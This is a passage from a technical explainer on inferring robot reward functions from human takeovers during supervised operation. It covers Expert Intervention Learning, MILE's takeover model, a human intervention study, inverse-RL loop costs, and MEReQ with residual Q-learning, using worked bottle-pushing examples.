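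Inferring a reward only partly solves this. In the bottle task, a height penalty learned from the tip's descent also applies to the steps before the takeover, so the robot would learn not to go high. But in the two-junction example, the person's left turn shows only that left is better than right at the bad junction. Without a feature that links the choices at the two junctions, the learner has no evidence that the bad junction is worth avoiding.

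### Counting silence as approval

The robot's own steps can supply some of the missing evidence. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposes Expert Intervention Learning, which also learns from the times when the person leaves the robot alone. The method assumes that the person considers some state-action pairs good enough and doesn't interfere while the robot stays within them, even if they would have acted differently. It also assumes that the person takes over as soon as the robot leaves these pairs and brings it back.

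The method gives each state-action pair a cost score $C(s,a)$, and the robot picks the action with the lowest score. The score only has to separate good steps from bad ones at a threshold $B$ and rank the person's actions first in states where they acted. Unlike a soft Q-function, it doesn't have to add up rewards over time.

| Steps | Label | What the score should satisfy | Penalty if it doesn't |
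|---|---|---|---|
| Early part of a policy segment | Good enough | $C(s,a) \le B$ | $\max(0,\ C(s,a) - B)$ |
| Last part before a takeover | Bad | $C(s,a) > B$ | $\max(0,\ B - C(s,a))$ |
| Expert segment | Person's choice | $C(s,a) < C(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'} \max(0,\ C(s,a) - C(s,a'))$ |

The labels can overlap. Just after a takeover, the person may be doing the right thing in a state that is still bad, so the designer can label the first part of an expert segment as bad too. After each round, the learner adds the new steps to all the earlier ones and refits the score.

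Whoever applies the method must choose how much of each policy segment counts as bad, and the right amount depends on how the robot plans. Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car and chose the last 15 steps before a takeover. The car's controller planned 15 steps ahead, about 3 metres, so when it reached a bad state it had usually been heading there for that long. They judged the planning horizon more important than the driver's reaction time, which was much shorter.

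On the real car, one trained supervisor taught each method to take a sharp right turn. Expert Intervention Learning needed 311 expert samples before it reliably avoided collisions, and HG-DAgger needed 223. But HG-DAgger's final policy steered much more jerkily, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of steering changes, against 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the person. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to training on recoveries, which are largely sharp corrections and lack the examples of smooth driving found in the steps where the person didn't intervene. In simulation, however, their method needed fewer expert samples than HG-DAgger.

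The simulated supervisor had an adjustable threshold for stepping in, and a middle setting worked best. A strict supervisor kept the car from visiting enough different states, and a lax one gave it almost no feedback. In the later paper, Spencer and colleagues also tried an inconsistent supervisor, a neural network that often gave similar-looking views of a racetrack very different scores. Both intervention methods learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, because some good steps were now labeled bad and some bad steps were labeled good.

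Chen and colleagues adapted the sorting for maximum-entropy inference. They drop the last fraction $\kappa$ of every policy segment and add the rest to the expert segments as though the person had produced it. They call these additions *pseudo-expert* samples. They do this because takeovers become rare as the robot improves, and a gradient computed from a handful of short segments is very noisy.

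With $\kappa = 0.2$, a value chosen only for illustration, the bottle run gives this:

| Policy segment | Steps kept | Steps dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1–20 | 21–25 |
| 38–70 | 38–63 | 64–70 |
| 79–100 | 79–95 | 96–100 |

The learner now has 83 steps instead of 20, and the robot took about three quarters of them. At an intervention rate of 5%, it would have taken about 94%. The formula also drops the end of the last segment, even though no takeover followed it. It drops more steps from long segments than from short ones, although people don't react more slowly after a long wait.

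A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues treat each kept step as a sample of what the person would do themselves. This is a much stronger claim than that of Spencer and colleagues, who ask only that a step the person tolerated should score below a threshold. In the simulated bottle task, if an arm pushed too high from the start, the stand-in supervisor's rule would not interrupt it until about step 26. The learner would drop steps 21–25 and keep the first 20 as examples of good pushing, even though the tip was too high in all of them. Chen and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic and want a more principled replacement.

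### Modelling the decision to take over

A person who doesn't intervene may approve of what the robot is doing, dislike it too little to bother, or expect the robot to correct itself. Korkmaz and Bıyık built a model in which all three affect the probability that the person takes over.

Suppose the person would take action $a$ if they had control. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of that action to them, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy they expect the robot to follow. The gain from taking over is

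$$\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big],$$

and it costs them an effort $c$. A *probit* model adds a random error $\varepsilon$ to stand for everything else that affects the decision, and gives it a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person takes over if $\Delta - c + \varepsilon > 0$. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, this happens with probability $\Phi(\Delta - c)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

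When the person stays silent, the record doesn't show what they would have done, so the model averages over their possible actions. It assumes that they are Boltzmann-rational, with $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$:

$$p(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\,\Phi\big(\Delta(s,a) - c\big)$$

For a Boltzmann-rational person, $\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$, because the normalising sum is the same for both actions and cancels. Korkmaz and Bıyık use this to replace every $Q$ in the formula with a log-probability. They can then fit the person's policy directly, without estimating a reward or value function.

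The three-push example shows how much the effort cost matters. The fitted values of heights 0, 0.5 and 1 were 0, −1.72 and −3.45, which give the person probabilities of 0.826, 0.147 and 0.026 of choosing each. Suppose the person feels certain that the robot will push at height 1. If they would have pushed at height 0, taking over gains them 3.45, so with an effort cost of 0.5 they take over with probability $\Phi(2.95) = 0.998$. This probability falls to $\Phi(1.23) = 0.89$ if they would have pushed at 0.5 and $\Phi(-0.5) = 0.31$ if they would have pushed at 1. Weighting these by how often the person would choose each push gives an overall takeover probability of 0.96. With an effort cost of 3, it is 0.57.

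| Push the person expects from the robot | Chance of takeover, $c = 0.5$ | Chance of takeover, $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Height 1 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Height 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Height 0 | 0.26 | 0.001 |

When taking over is easy, not intervening is informative, because the person is about 21 times as likely to let the robot continue if they expect a low push as if they expect a high one. When taking over is hard, they are only 2.3 times as likely to do so, and they let a middling push go 92% of the time. A supervisor with an awkward controller would therefore leave a record full of steps they didn't like, most of which would count as approved under the rule for pseudo-expert snippets.

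The model also implies that people are more likely to take over when they have a good action in mind. With a cost of 3 and a high push expected, the person would push at height 0 in 97% of takeovers, but only 83% of the time overall. Korkmaz and Bıyık leave this effect out by multiplying the overall chance of a takeover by the person's ordinary action probabilities. This is simpler, but it treats corrections as no better than the person's average behaviour.

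The method fits two neural networks together. One represents the person's policy, which the robot then uses as its own, and the other represents what the person expects the robot to do. For tasks with continuous actions, half of the training loss measures how well the networks predict whether the person takes over at each step, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts the person's actions when they do. Steps without a takeover affect the policy through the first half. The method learns a policy rather than reward weights. A learner could infer reward weights by using the same takeover formula with the soft Q-function for its current weights, since maximum-entropy inference already assumes a Boltzmann-rational person.

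The effort cost is the weak point. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand, and in simulation they tuned it to keep the person in control less than 30% of the time. They also had to change the spread of the random error from task to task, because the log-probabilities differ greatly in scale. The cost was 3 with a spread of 1 in a lunar-landing game, and 150 with a spread of 200 when a simulated arm pressed a button. These numbers don't measure anyone's effort. A supervisor can also hold back because taking over is too much effort or because they trust the robot, and the takeover record alone may not show which.

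In four simulated tasks, MILE did best or tied for best against five other methods given the same number of interventions. Two of the tasks were also run for 20 rounds of one episode each. In these, MILE matched the success rate of the expert correcting it within ten rounds and later exceeded it. The tests favoured MILE because the simulated supervisors decided when to step in using the same probit model that MILE fitted.

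Tests with people don't have that problem. MILE reached 80% success on a real arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, after four rounds of three runs each with a person correcting the robot. The methods it was compared with barely improved. Korkmaz and Bıyık then had ten participants supervise the same task. Their model predicted takeovers better than a rule that always predicts no takeover, and better than a neural network trained on the participant's earlier rounds. Both are weak baselines. The participants were in control about 30–40% of the time, so the rule is wrong on about a third of steps, and the network had only a few runs to learn from. The participants had also watched three runs of the robot beforehand, which helps satisfy the assumption that they know what to expect of it.

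Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state. A real supervisor may watch for a while, or wait for the robot to fail in a way that is easy to recover from.

### How people took over in practice

The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues allows a more direct check on these assumptions. It had eight supervisors and covered about 200,000 steps. The supervisors, who already knew how to operate a robot remotely, watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse while the simulated arm was learning.

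To judge each moment, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task by reinforcement learning, along with its value function $V^*$. The only reward was for finishing the task, so $V^*$ is roughly $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps the reference policy would still need to finish. A rising value means the arm is getting closer to finishing.

For every participant, the robot made less progress in the several steps before a takeover than it did elsewhere. But compared with the best available action, its most recent action was about equally good whether or not a takeover followed. People therefore don't seem to have been reacting to single bad actions, since the actions just before takeovers would then have been worse than the others.

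The bottle task from the start suggests why single actions are a poor guide to when people take over. A push at 8 cm gives the supervisor 0.31 less reward than a push at 2 cm. With an effort cost of 3, the probit formula gives a takeover probability of $\Phi(-2.69)$, or 0.4%. If the person instead compares the next ten steps of high pushing with ten steps of low pushing, the gap is about 3.1 and the probability is 54%. Robot actions are small, and taking over is only worth the effort across many of them. MILE computes the gap by replacing one action and following the person's own policy afterwards, so the gap will often be too small to explain a takeover.

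Teegavarapu and colleagues describe participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the finding is weaker, because it partly shows that they followed instructions.

The researchers also measured how good the corrections were. They divided the number of steps needed to finish after the person's action by the number needed after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse actions score higher. Full demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16. In 83% of expert segments, the arm moved toward the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it ended up further away. Even so, the person's action was better than the one the robot would have taken in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

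Maximum-entropy inference can tolerate random mistakes, but not all of these differences were random. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that some of the gap arose because people and the robot used different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The score also measures only speed, so a supervisor who moves slowly to avoid knocking over a bottle would score poorly even if they did exactly what they wanted.

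From these results, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model of when people step in, based on how much $V^*$ has risen over the last $k$ steps. If the rise is smaller than a threshold $\delta$, the person takes over with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with probability $\beta$.

They fitted one set of parameters for all participants and tasks, and got $k = 9$, $\delta = -0.158$, $\alpha = 0.599$ and $\beta = 0.377$. Because the threshold $\delta$ is negative, the value has to fall by more than 0.158 over nine steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm that is 50 steps from finishing has a value of about 0.61. Nine steps later, it would have to be about 80 steps from finishing to cross the threshold. That sounds more like dropping the object than stalling.

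The researchers then tested how well the model identified takeovers in held-out data. They compared it with a rule that takes over when the robot's current action is poor, and with random takeovers at the real rate.

| Rule | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

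Recent progress is the better predictor of takeovers, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted never happened. The model still leaves out most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment.

The progress model was meant to replace people when testing algorithms, so Teegavarapu and colleagues also checked whether it leads to the same conclusions. Four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks, in 48 runs. The researchers ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The progress model ranked all six in the same order as the real people did, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two rules did not. For example, the rule based on the current action was too favourable to HG-DAgger. A random ordering of six methods would match the human ranking only once in 720 tries. But this is one ranking from four people, two of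 the six methods were versions of the researchers' own, and a ranking doesn't show whether the differences between methods were the right size.

The 200,000 steps also make the main study look larger than it is. Steps within a run are closely related, and the relevant sample for a claim about how people intervene is the eight participants, all of whom had experience of remote operation. Each task had a fixed goal and a fixed starting position for the arm, and nobody supervised a physical robot.

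The study gives a reason to drop a fixed number of steps before each takeover instead of a fraction $\kappa$ of the segment. If people react to roughly the last nine steps, a $\kappa$ of 0.2 leaves some of those steps among the approved ones whenever the policy segment is shorter than 45 steps. The number nine won't carry over to a robot that moves at a different speed.

More fundamentally, the findings apply only partly to preferences, because the participants supervised a robot that was still learning to finish its task and mostly had failures to correct. The bottle-pushing arm already finishes its task, but it can push too high while making steady progress toward the goal. A model that measures progress only by completion would then predict no takeover. It would have to measure progress by the person's own reward, which is still unknown. The learner would therefore have to estimate the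 reward weights and the timing of takeovers together, much as MILE jointly fits the person's policy and their expectations of the robot.

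## Why inferring the whole human policy from interventions is costly

The most direct way to use the expert segments is to infer the person's entire reward from them and train the robot on it. If the estimate is good, the robot ends up with the policy the person would follow if they did the whole job. Chen and colleagues call this method MaxEnt-FT, where FT stands for fine-tuning. It repeats one cycle:

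1. Run the current policy under supervision and record the expert segments. In the first round, the current policy is the prior policy.
2. Stop if the intervention rate is below the target.
3. Fit every weight in the reward by maximising the likelihood of the expert segments.
4. Train the policy to be the maximum-entropy policy for the fitted reward, then return to step 1.

Chen and colleagues use MaxEnt-FT as a baseline that their own method has to beat, but MaxEnt-FT's main problems don't depend on how they implemented it. Most would affect any method that infers a full reward from takeovers.

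### Takeovers cover only disputed behaviour

Expert segments contain little information about the parts of the job the person is happy with. In the three-push example, the person chose between contact heights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the fitted height weight was −3.45. Suppose we add a second feature, progress, which is 1 if the bottle moves toward the goal and 0 if it stays put. All three pushes move the bottle toward the goal, so the observed average progress is 1, and the model's expected progress is also 1 whatever the weights are. The gradient for progress is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$, and the progress weight stays at zero if it starts there.

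This does no harm while the robot has the same three options. The robot could then get a fourth option, which is to stand still with the tip at height 0.

| Option | Height | Progress | Fitted reward | $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.453 |
| Push at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.72 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Push at 1 | 1 | 1 | −3.45 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
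| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.453 |

The robot stands still about 45% of the time. A progress weight of 3 would reduce this to 4%, and a weight of −3 would raise it to 94%. All three weights give the ten recorded pushes exactly the same probability, so a whole line of possible weights fits the data equally well, and more pushes of the same kind wouldn't narrow them down.

If the model had included standing still while fitting the weights, its expected progress would have been below 1 and the progress weight would have risen. MaxEnt-FT partly makes this correction, because it trains on the fitted reward and then compares the resulting behaviour with the person's. But what it can learn about progress is limited by the progress in the expert segments. In the 12-step segment from the bottle task, the person spends the first six steps lowering the tip without moving the bottle. If the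 other six steps are pushes, the average progress is 0.5. A learner that compares this segment with whole runs would learn weights that make the arm push only half the time.

### The prior policy is only a starting point

The prior policy doesn't appear in the likelihood in step 3 or the training objective in step 4. It only determines where the search begins. If the first fitted reward gives too little weight to progress, the arm gets worse at pushing, and the person has to take over to teach it something it could already do.

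Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in the simulated bottle task. After the first round, MaxEnt-FT's intervention rate rose to match that of the same method started from a random policy. They concluded that the prior saved human effort only in that first round. In a whiteboard-erasing task, however, starting from the prior cut the expert samples needed by about three quarters, although the results varied a lot between runs.

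Related research on *adversarial imitation learning* suggests why a good starting policy may not last. These methods train a policy on a reward that keeps changing to separate the policy's behaviour from the expert's. According to Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, experiments have consistently found that pretraining the policy on demonstrations helps very little, because the policy deteriorates early in the adversarial phase. They prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the expert after $K$ rounds. Pretraining the policy shrinks one term of the bound, but another depends on the initial reward $r^1$:

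$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(V^{E}_{r^*} - V^{1}_{r^*}\big) - \big(V^{E}_{r^1} - V^{1}_{r^1}\big)\Big]$$

Here $V^{E}$ and $V^{1}$ are the expected total rewards of the expert and the starting policy, and $r^*$ is the true reward. The term measures the error in the gap between the two policies when the gap is computed with the initial reward instead of $r^*$. If the initial reward is random, this error can be large, however good the starting policy is.

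Their solution is to pretrain the reward as well. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, and without discounting,

$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = r^*(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] - V(s).$$

Over a run, the added $V$ terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Replacing the true reward with the log-probability therefore leaves the difference in total reward between any two policies unchanged. Copying the demonstrations then provides both a starting policy and a matching starting reward.

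A supervised robot could similarly use the log-probabilities of its prior policy as a starting reward, so that early training wouldn't destroy its skills. Residual Q-learning also uses these log-probabilities. But Xu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't directly apply, because they pretrain on the expert's own demonstrations, while the robot's prior policy follows a different reward from the person's.

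### Data run short as the robot improves

When the intervention rate is 20%, collecting 1,000 expert samples takes 5,000 supervised steps, or 50 runs of the bottle task. At 5%, it takes 20,000 steps, or 200 runs, and the person spends 19,000 of those steps watching.

The gradient also gets noisier if the learner uses only the latest round. In Chen and colleagues' real-arm experiments, the supervisor watched ten runs per round. With 100 steps per run and 10 steps per takeover, that gives 20 takeovers at a 20% rate and five at 5%. The fitted three-push distribution has an average height of 0.1. If each takeover is one independent choice from that distribution, the standard error of the observed average is about 0.05 with 20 takeovers and 0.10 with five, which is as large as the average.

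Chen and colleagues report that this noise can destabilise training. Keeping segments from earlier rounds reduces the noise, but those segments start in states that the improved robot may no longer reach.

Noise does more damage when the learner fits the full reward, because it affects every weight, including those for behaviour that was already right. For example, if the bottle happened to move very little in a handful of takeovers, the learner would lower the progress weight, and an arm that had been pushing well would slow down.

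### Every reward update needs a policy

The learner has to recalculate the model's policy whenever the weights change. In the three-push example, this takes one line of arithmetic. For a robot arm, the learner has to find the new maximum-entropy policy and run it in a simulator. This creates a *nested loop*, in which an outer loop adjusts the reward and an inner loop solves a reinforcement learning problem for each adjustment. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, call this a strange inversion because it puts a harder problem inside one that ought to be easier.

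The economist John Rust proposed an algorithm with this structure in 1987. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the inner loop works on a grid of states, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the bottle task, six numbers describe the position and velocity of the tip, and four describe the positions of the bottle and goal on the table. A grid with ten points for each of these ten numbers has $10^{10}$ states.

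Neural networks avoid the grid but need a lot of training. Chen and colleagues trained the prior policy for the bottle task for 50,000 simulated steps. Training for that long after each of 100 weight updates would take five million steps, and the person has to wait between rounds while this training runs.

Expert data can reduce how much the learner must practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, traditional methods need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the task's length. If the learner starts in states the expert visited, the number needed per iteration grows only polynomially. But errors can then compound with the square of the task's length, so the paper's practical algorithm mixes these starts with ordinary ones. Wu and Choudhury instead add the expert's transitions to the inner loop's training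 data and use the expert's actions to improve its value estimates. On four simulated locomotion tasks, this reached 70% of expert performance 2 to 18 times faster. Takeovers could supply the expert data both methods need, but only for the parts of the task where the person stepped in.

### How later methods shortened the loop

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the robot's, and trains the robot to produce pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. Each round makes one small update to the classifier and one to the policy, rather than solving the inner problem fully. On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, even with few demonstrations. However, it needed about as much practice in the simulator as training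 the experts on the true reward did.

GAIL also gives no reusable reward, because a classifier that can no longer tell the two apart outputs 0.5 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by fixing the classifier's form:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

When the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ recovers that reward up to a constant, and $h$ represents the value function. This method, AIRL, still alternates between updating the classifier and improving the policy.

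Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the separate reward. A soft Q-function already determines a policy and the soft value $V$ of each state, and together with $V$ it also determines a reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The learner can therefore search over $Q$ alone. If $Q$ can be any function, this problem is concave and has a single maximum. $V$ is hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as a robot arm's movements, so the practical version also trains a policy.

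*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) keeps an explicit reward but takes only one policy-improvement step before each reward update. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this single-loop method reaches the same solution as maximum-entropy inference. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the guarantees to neural-network rewards if the network is wide enough.

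Some recent methods remove the loop. For linear systems, *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) needs one regression and one convex program, but a bottle that moves only while something touches it is not a linear system. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles more general tasks. Its method, LFIRL, first trains a *diffusion policy*, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. During training, the policy learns which small changes make an action more like the expert's. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, these changes also increase the soft Q-function, $Q$, so they give its slopes. LFIRL reconstructs $Q$ from these slopes and then calculates the reward from it. The slopes leave an unknown constant in each state, which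 LFIRL estimates by favouring small rewards that are consistent from one step to the next.

The paper compares training times in hours with the same budget of steps. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The kitchen task has four subtasks. DRAIL is an adversarial method that uses a diffusion model as its classifier.

| Method | Treatment of the loop | Push-T | Kitchen |
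|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Alternates reward and policy updates | 1.57 | 9.55 |
| DRAIL | Alternates classifier and policy updates | 1.95 | 3.33 |
| IQ-Learn | Searches over one Q-function | 8.55 | 13.72 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | One policy step per reward step | 9.50 | 18.42 |
| LFIRL | None | 0.62 | 1.87 |

IQ-Learn and maximum-likelihood inference were slower than AIRL on both tasks, so a simpler loop doesn't necessarily save time. LFIRL was the fastest. Across six tasks, its rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, the highest of the nine methods tested.

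Practice on real robots has also become more feasible. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to pick up and place objects in under 40 minutes, without a simulator or pretraining. Earlier methods often needed thousands of runs. The robot learned a model of how its actions change the scene and used it to plan while learning the reward. Success averaged 82% at the best saved checkpoint and 68% at the last. Han and colleagues didn't try AIRL on the real robot because it had almost never succeeded in simulation.

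These advances make computation much less of an obstacle, but takeovers still provide little information about undisputed behaviour and still become rarer as the robot improves. LFIRL's performance fell both times the researchers halved the number of full demonstrations, and a record of short corrections would be even sparser. Faster training also doesn't preserve the prior policy's skills unless the starting reward reflects them.

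A classifier may even make the coverage problem worse. If trained on expert segments from the bottle task, it would learn that a tip descending from 8 cm is typical of the person, and it could reward the arm for rising so that the arm can descend again.

### When to infer the full reward anyway

If the prior policy is poor, inferring the whole human policy loses little competence. The shortage of data is also less severe, because the person is in control most of the time. At an intervention rate of 80%, collecting 1,000 expert samples takes 1,250 supervised steps, and the intervention segments cover most of the task. Inferring only a difference from the prior would be harder to justify, since Chen and colleagues' version of that approach assumes that the prior policy is optimal for some reward.

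A new task is also a good reason to give full demonstrations. If the arm now has to lift the bottle and pour from it, the reward behind its pushing policy is mostly irrelevant. The person would probably do better to give a few demonstrations than to wait for the arm to make mistakes they can correct.

The full reward is also useful when the task stays the same but the robot or its surroundings change. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an explicit reward lets the robot find a new policy when the dynamics or constraints change. A reward made from log-probabilities is less suitable, because its $V$ terms depend on where each action led under the old dynamics. If a movement once brought the tip behind the bottle, that reward would still give it a high value after someone fitted a longer tool, even if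 the movement now knocked the bottle over. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to separate the reward from the dynamics, and in their transfer tests its state-only rewards still produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour after the dynamics had changed.

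## Inferring only the difference from the robot's existing policy

MEReQ (Maximum-Entropy Residual-Q Inverse Reinforcement Learning) keeps the robot's prior policy and infers only how the person's reward differs from the reward underlying that policy. Chen and colleagues presented it at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning. In the bottle task, the difference is a single penalty on the height of the tip. The arm's prior policy already pushes bottles toward goals, so the takeovers only have to show what should change.

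(Roboticists also use "residual" for a correction to the action itself. In *Res-HIL* (2026), for example, a second policy adds its output to the action of a frozen one. MEReQ adds its correction to the reward, then works out which actions follow.)

### The likelihood of a residual

Chen and colleagues write the person's reward as the prior reward plus a weighted sum of features:

$$r_{\text{person}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \theta_R^\top f_R(s,a)$$

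The features $f_R$ are those on which the person and the prior policy may disagree, and $\theta_R$ holds their weights. The second term is the *residual reward*, $r_R$. In the bottle task, $f_R$ could contain only the height of the tip, whose true weight is −0.8.

Engineers who still have the prior reward can add to it. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García et al., 2025) does this, learning the added part from comparisons between pairs of short clips. In a simulated button-pressing task, the robot reached 100% success, while fine-tuning the same starting reward stalled at 20%. MEReQ is meant for the harder case where only the policy is available, perhaps because it was learned by imitating demonstrations, without a written reward.

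Substituting the new expression into the likelihood of $n$ expert segments gives

$$L(\theta_R) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[r(\xi^e_k) + \theta_R^\top f_R(\xi^e_k) - \log Z_k(\theta_R)\Big], \qquad Z_k(\theta_R) = \sum_{\xi} p(\xi)\, e^{\,r(\xi) + \theta_R^\top f_R(\xi)} .$$

Here $r(\xi)$ and $f_R(\xi)$ are totals over a segment, the sum in $Z_k$ runs over all segments as long as the $k$-th, and $p(\xi)$ accounts for outcomes that depend on chance. No one can calculate $L$ without knowing $r$. But the learner only needs its gradient, and $r(\xi^e_k)$ doesn't contain $\theta_R$, so its derivative is zero. The derivative of the other term is

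$$\frac{\partial \log Z_k}{\partial \theta_R} = \sum_{\xi} \frac{p(\xi)\, e^{\,r(\xi) + \theta_R^\top f_R(\xi)}}{Z_k(\theta_R)}\, f_R(\xi) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_R(\xi_k)\big],$$

which leaves

$$\nabla L(\theta_R) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(f_R(\xi^e_k) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_R(\xi_k)\big]\Big).$$

This is again the observed features minus the expected ones, now only for the features in dispute. The prior reward $r$ no longer appears in the observed part, but it still affects the expected part because it helps determine which segments are likely. Chen and colleagues estimate the expected part by running the maximum-entropy policy for $r + r_R$ in a simulator and averaging the features it produces. To do this, they first need to build that policy without knowing $r$.

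### Residual Q-learning

*Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) had already solved this problem for a hand-written residual reward. The solution uses the fact that a maximum-entropy policy's probabilities contain information about its values.

The derivation needs a *temperature* $\alpha$, which was 1 in the earlier formulas. Values are divided by the temperature before being exponentiated, so a policy with a low temperature chooses the best action more consistently. For the prior policy, with soft Q-function $Q^*$ and soft value $V^*$,

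$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

$Q^*$ also satisfies the soft Bellman equation, $Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$. The adapted policy has its own temperature $\hat\alpha$ and a soft Q-function $\hat Q$ for the combined reward:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + r_R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat\alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{\hat Q(s',a')/\hat\alpha}\Big]$$

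Li and colleagues define the *residual Q-function* as $Q_R = \hat Q - Q^*$. Subtracting the prior's Bellman equation from the new one cancels $r$:

$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat\alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{\hat Q(s',a')/\hat\alpha} - V^*(s')\Big]$$

$V^*$ is still unknown. Now replace $\hat Q(s',a')$ with $Q_R(s',a') + V^*(s') + \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')$. Since $V^*(s')$ is the same for every action, it comes out of the sum and the logarithm as a plain $+V^*(s')$, which cancels the $-V^*(s')$:

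$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat\alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{(Q_R(s',a') + \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s'))/\hat\alpha}\Big]$$

Everything on the right is now available: the residual reward, the prior policy's probabilities and the current estimate of $Q_R$. The learner applies the equation repeatedly until $Q_R$ settles. The adapted policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{(Q_R(s,a) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s))/\hat\alpha} .$$

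If both temperatures are 1, this simplifies to $\hat\pi \propto \pi\, e^{Q_R}$. The robot multiplies each action's probability under its existing policy by the correction $e^{Q_R}$, then renormalizes.

The correction looks ahead. Suppose an arm first chooses which side of the bottle to approach from, and the prior picks left or right with equal probability. From the left, it then pushes at heights 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. From the right, it pushes at height 0 with probability 0.9 and at height 1 with probability 0.1. The residual reward is −4.31 times the height of the push, with no discounting and both temperatures at 1. Choosing a side earns no residual reward, but

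$$Q_R(\text{left}) = \log(0.2 + 0.3\,e^{-2.15} + 0.5\,e^{-4.31}) = -1.42, \qquad Q_R(\text{right}) = \log(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-4.31}) = -0.10 .$$

The adapted arm goes right 79% of the time because the prior mostly pushes low from there. Computing ordinary soft Q-values for the residual reward alone and multiplying the prior by their exponentials would instead send the arm left slightly more than half the time, because this calculation leaves out what the prior will do next.

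Li and colleagues tested this shortcut on a simulated parking task, where the residual reward penalised touching the edges of the space. It did much worse than residual Q-learning. They also tested the full method on three other simulated tasks, including highway driving, where the adapted car should keep to the right. In the parking task, a prior policy trained by reinforcement learning parked successfully in 99.1% of runs but stayed inside the lines in only 57.6%. After adaptation, it parked in 98.7% of runs and stayed inside the lines in 96.1%. A prior policy trained by imitation parked in only 70.9% of runs, and adaptation raised this to only 83.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that a poor prior policy limits what the adapted one can achieve.

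### The two loops

Chen and colleagues combine the two parts in an outer loop that takes the person's time and an inner loop that takes simulator time.

1. Set the residual weights $\theta_R$ to zero and the current policy $\hat\pi$ to the prior policy $\pi$.
2. Run $\hat\pi$ under supervision and record the expert and policy segments.
3. Calculate the intervention rate $\lambda$, and finish if it is below the target $\delta$.
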